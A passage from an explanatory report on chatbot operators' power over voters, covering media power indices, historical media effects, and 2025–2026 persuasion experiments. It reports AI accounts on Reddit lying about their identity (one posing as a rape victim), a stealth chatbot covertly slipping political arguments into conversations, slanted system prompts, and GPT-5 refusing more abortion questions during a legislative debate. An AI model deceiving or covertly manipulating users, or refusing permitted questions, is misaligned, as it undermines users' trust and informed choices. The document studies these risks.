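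| Chatbot's attention share | Power index | Largest defeat the operator could overturn | Share of the vote it controls if 9% of voters are naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 52.6% to 47.4% | 0.45% |
| 20% | 25% | 62.5% to 37.5% | 1.8% |
| 40% | 66.7% | 83.3% to 16.7% | 3.6% |

The index rises faster than the attention share because each voter the owner gains also hears less from other sources. The gap between the last two columns shows how much depends on voters' gullibility. If 9% of voters are naive, even a chatbot with 40% of all attention could decide only fairly close elections, though many elections are close.

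An earlier draft of Prat's *Media Power* (2015) used a study of Fox News to estimate how many viewers an owner could sway, and concluded that 91% of voters were immune. On that estimate, News Corp, which then owned Fox, still had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election. In the simple worst case, its media power index for 2012 was 22%, which corresponds to an attention share of about 18%. Prat explains in *Can we measure media power?* that a company with this index could have turned a defeat by 61% to 39% into a narrow win, if every assumption held. Comcast had an index of 15% and Time Warner 12%. The most powerful newspaper, the New York Times, ranked around tenth.

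Today's chatbots probably fall below the first row of the table. If the 13% of Americans who get news from chatbots use them as one source in four, all chatbots together have an attention share of about 3%, split among several companies. One in four is a guess, but even one in two would give only 6.5%. Columbia Business School reports that Prat and Patrick Kennedy found at least one media organisation with an attention share of 8% or more in each of the 36 countries they studied. A chatbot that became the main news source for a fifth of the population would overtake News Corp's 2012 position.

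#### What the index leaves out

The index deliberately overstates an owner's power in some respects, since real voters may become suspicious or change their source, and another biased owner may push the other way. But it could understate a chatbot's power. Prat assumes that equal time with two sources gives a voter equal information, because no systematic evidence allows a better comparison. Ten minutes of a chatbot answering a voter's own objections might affect her more than ten minutes of television, or less if her questions are unrelated to politics.

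It is also hard to decide whose attention share an AI answer should count towards. If ChatGPT summarises a New York Times report, the newspaper found the facts and OpenAI's model selected which ones to repeat. Prat faced a similar problem with Google News and counted it as a separate source, because Google could change the algorithm that picks the stories. The argument is stronger for a chatbot, which also writes the text. Arguably, a developer's share should also include people who use its model through other companies' products, because the developer's post-training affects the answers those products give.

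Finally, the index covers only a choice between two candidates. An owner may care more about keeping a subject out of the news, which need not help any candidate, as in the example of the agent that ranks data centre protests low.

### What earlier media owners achieved

Prat's worst case describes what an owner might do. Researchers have also measured what happened when particular channels reached some voters and not others.

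#### Berlusconi's television

Silvio Berlusconi built up Italy's Mediaset television network in the early 1980s, about a decade before he entered politics. Roughly half of the population had a good signal in 1985, and almost everyone did by the end of 1990. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compared towns that could watch Mediaset before 1985 with similar towns that got it later. Hills block television signals, so places close together could have very different reception for reasons unrelated to politics.

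In 1994, when Silvio Berlusconi first ran for office, his party's vote share was about 1 percentage point higher in towns that had early access to his television channels. The difference lasted for five elections, until 2008. Among people who were under 10 or at least 55 when they first received the channels, the difference was close to 10 points.

In those early years, about 90% of Mediaset's airtime was light entertainment and films, and it introduced newscasts only in 1991. Durante and colleagues found that people who had watched as children later did worse on tests of numeracy and literacy and took less interest in politics. They also found that Berlusconi's party was especially popular with such voters. Older viewers had grown attached to the channels and went on to watch their pro-Berlusconi newscasts. Chatbots could have an effect similar to the one on older viewers. Someone who has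 used a chatbot for years to plan meals and write letters may be more ready to trust its answers about an election.

Berlusconi's control of the news had a larger effect. Between 2008 and 2012, Italy switched to digital television region by region, which gave viewers about ten times as many free channels. According to VoxEU, western towns in Piedmont switched in autumn 2009 and eastern towns a year later, and Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015) compared towns a few kilometres apart on either side of the boundary. They found in *Telecracy* that the switch reduced the vote for Berlusconi's coalition by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points, with the largest falls in towns with older and less educated voters.

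This is the strongest evidence that concentrated ownership can matter a great deal. Italians knew that Berlusconi controlled most of the old channels, yet their votes changed when they got more channels to choose from, so knowing who owns a source evidently doesn't cancel its influence. The result also shows that competition can remove part of that influence within about a year.

#### Fox News and newspapers

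Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies in about 20% of American towns added the conservative channel Fox News. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns with and without it. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where the channel was available. This average includes people who never watched it.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) estimated Fox News's effect on voting by using the fact that people watch a channel more if it has a low channel number. Where Fox's position led people to watch 2.5 extra minutes a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. Using a model built on such differences, they estimated that without Fox the Republican candidate would have received 3.59 points less of the two-party vote in 2004 and 6.34 points less in 2008. These estimates are less certain than the 0.3-point effect because nobody has observed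 those elections without Fox News. Yurukoglu said they were higher than he would have guessed, according to the Benton Institute's *A New study shows that Fox News is more powerful than we ever imagined*.

For newspapers, by contrast, Prat cites research by Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson that ruled out even moderate effects on party vote shares when partisan papers opened or closed in the United States between 1869 and 2004. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that a newspaper's owner had no significant effect on its slant. A likely explanation is that papers write what their local readers want, and an owner who ignored those readers would lose money. A chatbot company with paying subscribers faces some of the same pressure.

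#### X's feed

Social platforms select posts that other people have written. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this selection in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

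Before the experiment, 24% of participants had used the chronological feed. Among them, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved in a conservative direction compared with those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7) and 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2). On a combined index of attitudes to policies and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). The feed had no measurable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

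Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not change political attitudes. The algorithm had shown posts by conservative activists more often and posts by news organisations 58% less often. New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow some of those activists, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people who later turn the algorithm off still see the accounts it led them to follow. This could explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only tested turning the algorithm off, found no political effect. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure.

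The experiment doesn't show that Musk ordered the algorithm to favour conservatives. It took place about a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before he bought the company. An algorithm that rewards engagement may favour these posts without any such order.

Seven weeks of X's feed had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times the 0.034 from eight weeks of stealth persuasion in the experiment by Velez and his co-authors. The confidence intervals overlap, and one study covered several topics while the other covered only basic income. But a real difference is plausible, because a feed shows political posts every time its user opens it, while the stealth chatbot often had no chance to raise its subject.

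### What is new about conversational AI

People who think chatbots give their owners a new kind of power usually point to some of the features in this table. Most of these features have precedents, but no earlier medium combined them all.

| | Newspaper or broadcaster | Social platform | Conversational AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content | Journalists employed by the owner | Users | A model trained by the developer |
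| Does each person see something different? | Seldom | Yes, a different selection | Yes, down to the wording |
| How fast can a change reach everyone? | By the next edition or programme | Minutes or hours | Minutes for a system prompt |
| Whose cooperation does the owner need? | Editors and reporters | Engineers | Engineers, sometimes only one |

#### The operator both selects and writes

A search engine chooses which pages to list, and their authors remain responsible for what they wrote. A chatbot chooses the sources and also writes the answer, so it can change the emphasis without leaving any source out. Newspaper owners have always had power over both selection and wording, and conversational AI combines the two again at the scale of a search engine.

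Readers can check a chatbot's sources by following its links. Across 27 countries, 4% of people told the Reuters Institute that they always or often clicked through from AI to the original news, compared with 19% for search. The AI figure is lower partly because only 9% of people in those countries used chatbots for news. Nearly half of those users therefore say they regularly click through, though people may overstate such habits.

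#### Conversations are private and differ between users

Chatbot output is harder for outsiders to examine than a newspaper and, to a lesser degree, than a social media feed. Anyone could buy a Hearst newspaper, read what its other readers saw and write an angry reply. Feeds made this harder because users see different things, as in Zittrain's example of a voting reminder shown only to some of them. The posts in a feed are still public, though, and Gauthier and colleagues could measure how X selected them because hundreds of participants let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. A chatbot's sentences may never appear on anyone else's screen, so researchers would need people to hand over whole conversations, including those about their health or marriage.

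#### One change reaches everyone at once

National broadcasters could do this decades ago. Prat cites evidence that coverage on Italian state television changed suddenly and significantly when Berlusconi came to power. X can likewise change its algorithm for all users in an afternoon. An AI operator has an advantage over a broadcaster because its change also affects answers to questions nobody anticipated, on thousands of subjects. But the operator has less control over the result. A presenter can read out a script, whereas xAI's edits to Grok pushed some answers the opposite way from the rest.

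#### Few people need to cooperate

This difference seems to me the hardest to find a precedent for.

A press owner who wanted a campaign against a politician needed reporters to write it and editors to print it, and any of them could refuse, resign or tell a rival paper. A chatbot's owner may need only one person who can edit the system prompt, as the unauthorised change to Grok in May 2025 showed. A lasting and precise slant takes more work, usually in post-training, and the engineers who do it can object or leak as journalists can. But the chatbot's millions of daily answers are produced by a model rather than by employees who could resign.

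### McKenna's argument from scale and ownership

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna argues that this concentration of supply is worrying even if AI is no more persuasive than people. He sets aside lies and malicious users, and considers only companies that offer genuine arguments for conclusions they believe.

He begins by observing that most public questions have good arguments on several sides, and that nobody can think of them all alone. People depend on a "marketplace of arguments" supplied by the media, universities, think tanks and one another, which works well if it offers a fair sample of the arguments that exist. Producing an argument and getting others to read it takes people time and effort, which limits how much any one person can contribute. AI largely removes that limit, but only a few companies can afford to build the leading models, so those companies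 could decide which arguments are plentiful and which are rare. Even well-meaning owners would distort the market if they were wrong about which arguments were good.

McKenna relies on studies from 2023 and 2024 that found AI about as persuasive as humans. That premise is out of date, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have found that AI is more persuasive than experts in text conversations. But McKenna's conclusion doesn't depend on the premise, and stronger persuasion would only add to the concern.

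A more serious problem is that he infers domination of the market from the quantity of arguments. A company could generate a million essays against a wealth tax without anyone reading them. Prat's attention share adds the missing measure, since an operator dominates the marketplace only if people get their arguments from it. On current figures, they mostly don't get them from chatbots, at least for news.

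Chatbots can also make a wider range of arguments available. As McKenna acknowledges, a model will usually produce arguments for almost any side if a user asks, "within certain limits set during the training phase". A tenant with no lobbyist can get a decent case for rent control in a minute. The operator's power lies in control over those limits and over which side the model presents when the user hasn't asked for one.

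### Rivals, switching and open models

Competition is the main reason to doubt that any operator could exploit the worst case. Americans who use chatbots have used more than two on average, and those systems often disagree. For example, when Convovo made GPT and Grok choose candidates, they mostly chose from opposite parties. A user who consulted both would at least learn that the answer was open to dispute. Competition offers less protection if all the systems omit the same information, or if each user settles on the one whose answers match her views.

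Changing chatbots is easy, since many are free and a user can type the same question into another one within seconds. But people switch only if they have noticed a reason to, and many keep whatever they are given first. X let users choose the chronological feed, yet 76% of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default. A personal agent is harder to leave than a feed, because its user may lose years of stored notes and have to reconnect her email, calendar and bank.

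Open-weight models provide a different kind of protection. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, write a new system prompt or train it further. A university or newspaper could therefore run a chatbot whose answers the developer cannot change, because the developer cannot alter a downloaded copy. But the leanings from the original training remain unless someone trains them away.

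These models also weaken McKenna's point about the cost of entry, because a small organisation can build on one without paying for pre-training. Finding an audience is harder. Every chatbot in the Pew table is a service that a company runs, and most people will probably keep using whichever chatbot is already on their phone or in their search engine.

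## How far can an operator shift people's opinions?

An operator can shift people's opinions a great deal through a long conversation about the subject, but very little through arguments they come across in passing. In recent experiments, one openly persuasive conversation moved people by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, though most of the effect faded within months. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved a hypothetical vote by about 1 percentage point. Nobody has tested a determined campaign that slants a chatbot's answers, sources and news summaries together.

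### One open conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data, so they could not quietly pick the most striking analysis afterwards.

In the first experiment, people typed messages to a partner who argued for one of ten stances on British policy. They did not know whether the partner was a person or an AI model. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, which had worked best in earlier research.

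The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to champion debaters. One group consisted of the best performers in a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for changing minds. For the third experiment, the researchers hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. AI beat every group:

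| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

In the first two experiments, AI's average effect was larger than the estimated effect of any of the 275 human persuaders. AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten issues. Among people who began by opposing the stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

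The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The 14.7 pence difference came partly from more people giving, but mostly from larger gifts. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. This criticism is fair and applies even more to votes, which people may care about much more than a small windfall.

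#### Why AI was more persuasive

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether these differences in length and speed explained the result.

The researchers first gave 43 returning debaters eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them talk to the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters became 1 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The researchers then made a version of the AI write messages of human length at human speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

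The researchers changed speed and length together, so the test can't separate their effects. Other results suggest that the amount of information mattered most. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. It remains unclear whether every claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

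An operator already has this advantage, because chatbots produce long answers in seconds without being told to. It may be smaller for voice assistants, since listeners can take in only a limited number of words a minute.

#### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People were almost no more likely to feel that a partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

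In the larger study that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in 2025, more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed several hundred issues with 19 models, which moved their opinions by around 10 points on average (Simon 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, depending on the model. The most effective prompts told the model to pack its answers with facts. But some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate, as Simon points out in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*.

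This is probably because a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of reliable ones. The link isn't inevitable, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. Inaccuracy is risky for an operator because journalists can check false claims. Users alone apparently provide little protection against them.

#### How long the effect lasts

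In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

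This fading weakens the case that one conversation can permanently change a population's views. It matters less to an operator trying to win a particular vote, because the operator could concentrate its efforts in the week before. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

People who use chatbots also know that they are talking to AI, unlike the participants in these experiments. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports that believing this made people easier to persuade. His participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed their partner was a person and others believed it was a chatbot. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in trying to persuade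 a program whose position they assumed was fixed. People may defend a political view more vigorously than a preference about exercise, so the result may not hold for elections.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Participants in persuasion experiments agree to spend several minutes on a political subject, which few chatbot users do on an ordinary day. Velez and colleagues designed their experiment to study people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

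The researchers emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads. For four weeks, participants used it to plan trips and look up facts, and many brought over their preferences from the chatbot they already used. They were then randomly assigned, 1,422 to the stealth chatbot and 1,738 to an unmodified one. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

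The stealth chatbot's system prompt told it to bring up universal basic income when a conversation already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and had to leave the subject out if there was no natural opening. A second model checked its replies and removed closing paragraphs in which the argument looked forced.

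The resulting shift was 0.034 standard deviations, only just distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. The researchers found no detectable effect in any one of seven weekly surveys and no sign that the shift grew over time.

#### Why the effect was so small

The models themselves could persuade people. In a test of the same two models before launch, a single conversation about basic income shifted people's opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

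The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, which explains part of the difference. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Over the next three weeks, that share rose to 60%. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

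Openings do not seem to be the whole explanation, because even people who heard the argument moved much less than those who had the open conversation. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase (0.034 ÷ 0.51) gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who heard it because of the experiment, which is a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

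The argument itself must therefore have been weak. Stealth conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades by providing a lot of information, because two sentences in an answer about household budgets can't contain dozens of facts. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

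The contrast might also be smaller a few months later, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the stealth group had last seen an argument weeks before. Among those who had an opening for an argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the average. That comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers chose it after seeing the data and those people may differ from the rest. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted.

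#### Did users notice?

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, with differences of about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this would risk losing customers.

The risk appears modest, however. The stealth group trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. Participants had also agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasion, which could have made them more alert than ordinary users. The open conversation was much easier to recognise. People rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat on how likely it was to be an attempt to persuade them.

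### Slanted answers to questions people ask

Besides adding brief asides or campaigning openly, an operator can wait until users ask about a subject and slant the answer. The closest test of this is a smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran during the weeks when participants were getting used to the chatbot.

They paid people to discuss social media with it. Through the system prompt, they instructed it to present a more positive view of social media to some participants and a balanced account of the advantages and disadvantages to the others. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240) in favour of social media, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101. One slanted discussion shifted opinions about five times as much as eight weeks of asides about basic income, but less than half as much as a conversation designed to change people's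 minds.

How much an operator could achieve this way depends on how often people ask about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the political scientist Jonathan Nagler classified between 5% and 18% of queries to Grok and ChatGPT as political. Most were requests for facts, and the answer to a question such as "When is the election?" is hard to slant.

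Even the 5.75% figure is higher than the 3.4% of conversations in which the stealth chatbot mentioned basic income. An operator who slanted every political answer would have more opportunities than that chatbot, but would have to spread them over hundreds of subjects. The slant would also be easier to detect, because outside researchers could find it in many answers.

ChatGPT's answers already lean slightly towards each user's own politics. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 Americans ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions with memory on and off. Two AI judges rated the answers without being told which were personalised. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The sources and tone hardly differed, and ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in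 only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from which points the answers emphasised.

These results are preliminary, and they give no evidence that OpenAI intended the slant. Personalisation of this kind would tend to confirm people's existing views, whereas the stealth chatbot argued against them. But the results do show that a model can adjust its emphasis for each user in ways that a single answer would not reveal. This can happen without any intent to persuade, and an operator who wanted to persuade users could use the same memory.

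### What this means for an electorate

Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum on basic income and 4 million of them (40%) use the same chatbot. That share is close to the 44% of American adults who ever use ChatGPT. The next table applies the estimates from Velez and colleagues to those 4 million users, assuming they use the chatbot as often as the paid participants did.

| Method | Users reached | Change among them (percentage points) | Votes changed | Share of all votes |
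|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth persuasion of every user | 4,000,000 | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 40,000 (−64,000 to 148,000) | 0.4% |
| An open conversation with 5% of users | 200,000 | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) | 42,000 (33,800 to 49,800) | 0.42% |
| An open conversation with every user | 4,000,000 | 21 | 840,000 | 8.4% |

Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so 40,000 switches change the gap between the two sides by 80,000 votes. The stealth campaign could reverse a result only if the gap was smaller than 0.8 percentage points. This estimate is very uncertain, because the interval ranges from the campaign backfiring to it changing the gap by almost 3 points.

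Open conversations with about 5% of users would match the stealth effect on all of them (1 ÷ 21 = 4.8%). Measured in standard deviations, the share is about 9% (0.034 ÷ 0.36), or 380,000 users. The vote estimate comes from one survey question and the standard deviations from three, and rounding a result as small as 1 point makes the 5% figure less exact. On either measure, an operator would gain more from persuading a minority at length than from hinting to everyone.

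Reaching that minority may not be difficult in a prominent contest. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But many of them may only have wanted to know where to vote, and people who seek out political information often have firm opinions. An operator who argued openly with 200,000 of them would also have to expect some to publish the conversation.

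#### Why a one-sided campaign would work differently

The referendum table counts every change of opinion as a gain for the operator, but the chatbot in the experiment argued against basic income with supporters and for it with opponents. Of the 1,422 people in the stealth group, 903 had a chatbot told to argue against basic income and 519 had one told to argue for it, though many never heard the argument. If 1% of each of these two groups had changed their vote as intended, about nine people would have switched to "no" and five to "yes". The net change would have been about a quarter of a percentage point, although the measured effect was a full point.

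A real campaign would argue for the same side with every user, but it can't gain votes from people who already support that side. If 1.6 million of the 4 million users already favour basic income, the campaign can win over only the other 2.4 million, and a 1-point effect among them would produce 24,000 votes instead of 40,000. Repeatedly hearing favourable arguments might make supporters less likely to change their minds, but the experiment did not measure this.

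The effects also depended on which side the chatbot argued. Stealth persuasion moved opponents towards basic income by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters away from it by 0.022, probably because favourable arguments were easier to work into a conversation. In open conversations, supporters moved more than opponents, by 0.42 compared with 0.22. If these figures are right, a campaign for basic income would need open conversations with about a quarter of the opponents (0.057 ÷ 0.22) to match the effect of stealth persuasion on all of them. The figures come from small groups that the researchers compared after seeing the data, so the quarter is a rough guide at best. Even so, the 5% figure could be far off for a campaign that takes one side.

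### What happened in the 2026 midterms

The US midterms of November 2026 were the first in which half of adults used chatbots and campaigns had access to models that could out-argue professionals. Few signs of mass persuasion have emerged so far.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Some also had AI text with voters, as CBS News describes in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more. That would be 170 to 340 people out of 100,000 targeted voters. Fears about faked videos also seem to have been exaggerated. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) quotes a report from Harvard's Ash Center that found no prominent case, as of late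 October, of a deepfake misleading a particular group of voters.

Tadepalli also makes a weak argument from the election results that AI advertising did not persuade voters. Republicans paid for about 90% of it, so if it had worked, they should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls go wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Advertisements made with AI also have little in common with a conversation that answers a voter's own objections.

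We can learn little about operators from any of this. A campaign has to interrupt people who would rather be left alone, while an operator's users start the conversation themselves. The midterms would be direct evidence only if an operator had tried to influence them, and there is no evidence that one did.

Chatbots could still affect the vote by getting facts wrong, since someone who goes to the wrong polling place may lose her vote without changing her mind. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were making mistakes about voting and recommending candidates. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, which found that answers about when, where and how to vote were 92% to 95% accurate in most cases, but less accurate in Spanish.

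### How reassuring is the evidence?

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. People have little time for politics, distrust political messages and find reasons to dismiss what they don't want to hear. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. On those figures AI makes campaigning cheaper but does not transform it. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments and news organisations will erode trust in them.

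Linch reaches a similar conclusion about persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and holding an audience. He places current AI between an average person and an average professional, because its visible effects on the world are much smaller than the experiments would suggest. As contrary evidence, he describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts, which used the older model GPT-4o, changed more minds than about 98% of human users, partly by lying about who they were. One posed as a rape victim. People on that forum have asked to hear opposing arguments, so the case supports Simon's view that attention comes first. It also suggests that experiments with honest chatbots may underestimate how persuasive dishonest ones are.

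Simon's argument about attention applies better to campaigns than to operators. Most of the cost of persuading a voter comes from reaching her, and the operator of a popular chatbot has already done that. The operator still needs her to pay attention to politics, but it has some control over that too. Velez and colleagues nearly doubled the share of people exposed to their argument in three weeks by changing the news digest and the suggested topics. A company that runs a personal agent could make similar changes every day.

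The stealth experiment also tested a cautious operator, who used only the system prompt and allowed the chatbot one mention per conversation. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that biased sources or post-training for persuasion could have produced larger effects. More forceful arguments would probably make users more suspicious, but nobody has measured how quickly suspicion grows compared with influence.

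Basic income was an easy subject in some ways. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians rarely discuss it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. During the study, only 0.04% of conversations concerned abortion and 0.3% immigration, so the same chatbot would have had far fewer chances to discuss those subjects, and it would have faced more settled opinions. Velez and colleagues therefore expect smaller effects in a prominent election. Still, conversations with AI can influence which candidate people prefer. Simon describes a 2025 study in *Nature* in which participants in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates, and their preferences moved more than they did after traditional video advertisements.

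The weekly surveys give no reason to expect the effects of brief asides to build up, but eight weeks of data can't show what happens when someone relies on a chatbot for years. The opinions of participants who trusted the chatbot beforehand shifted by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the others. This difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if trust made people easier to influence.

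The experiment also tested the chatbot alone, with nothing in participants' social media feeds or newspapers arranged to support it. An owner who controlled both a chatbot and a social network could promote posts about a subject, wait for users to ask the chatbot whether they were true, and slant the answers. The posts would give the chatbot chances to influence users that the stealth chatbot lacked, and its answers would look like independent confirmation. No experiment has tested this combination.

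An operator can also influence a contest without addressing voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns all depend on a few leading models, the companies that supply them can sway the result by deciding which positions those models will argue for. For example, a tenants' group and a landlords' association might pay for the same subscription, but the model might give one of them 37 well-chosen claims per conversation and refuse to help the other.

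## What happens to public debate when many people rely on the same few systems?

When many people rely on the same few AI systems, their writing becomes more alike and they are more likely to share the same mistakes, even if no operator intends this. They may also become better informed, because chatbots mostly repeat what experts believe. The evidence that these systems affect writing is stronger than the evidence that they affect how divided people are.

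### Influence without persuasion

Researchers who study the press distinguish agenda-setting, which affects the subjects people think about, from framing, which affects how they see those subjects. A chatbot's answer can do both. Someone who asks about the main issues in an election might get a list of five that leaves out a sixth. Newspaper editors also choose what to leave out, but rival editors seldom all drop the same story, whereas users of one chatbot will often get similar lists.

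*Sociopolitical Risks of AI* warns that journalists, policymakers and citizens increasingly consult the same systems, so their work may converge on shared defaults. For example, a reporter might ask a chatbot for questions to put to a candidate, while the candidate's adviser asks the same chatbot which questions to expect. Neither would notice a question that the chatbot left out.

Framing has a small but measurable effect on readers' views. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes an experiment in which Karell and other researchers gave people summaries that GPT-4o had written with a political slant. Liberal summaries moved readers of all political views slightly to the left, while conservative ones had a detectable effect only on conservatives. AI can also frame news for people who never use a chatbot. Roper reports in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* that Google has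 begun testing replacing publishers' headlines with its own.

People may also pick up an AI system's slant while they write with it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research from March 2026 in which AI suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored them.

AI systems can refuse to discuss a subject, and how often they refuse can change without notice. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe their project AI Watchman, which asks AI models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing more questions about abortion. A week later its refusal rate was back to normal. Metaxa and Engler can't tell whether OpenAI made the change deliberately, but people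 got less help from the chatbot on abortion during a week when they were especially likely to want it.

### Mistakes that many people share

Chatbots make mistakes about the news. Metaxa and Engler cite a NewsGuard test from late 2025 in which ten leading models endorsed false claims 35% of the time. In a BBC test earlier that year, 19% of answers introduced factual errors, although the BBC had given the chatbots its own articles to work from. Newer models may do better, but even rare mistakes can matter if many people make the same ones.

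Suppose 1,001 townspeople vote on whether a new bridge would reduce traffic. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will almost certainly be right, because it is very unlikely that more than 500 people will be wrong at once. If everyone instead adopts the answer of one chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each voter is more likely to be right, but there is a 10% chance that the whole town is wrong.

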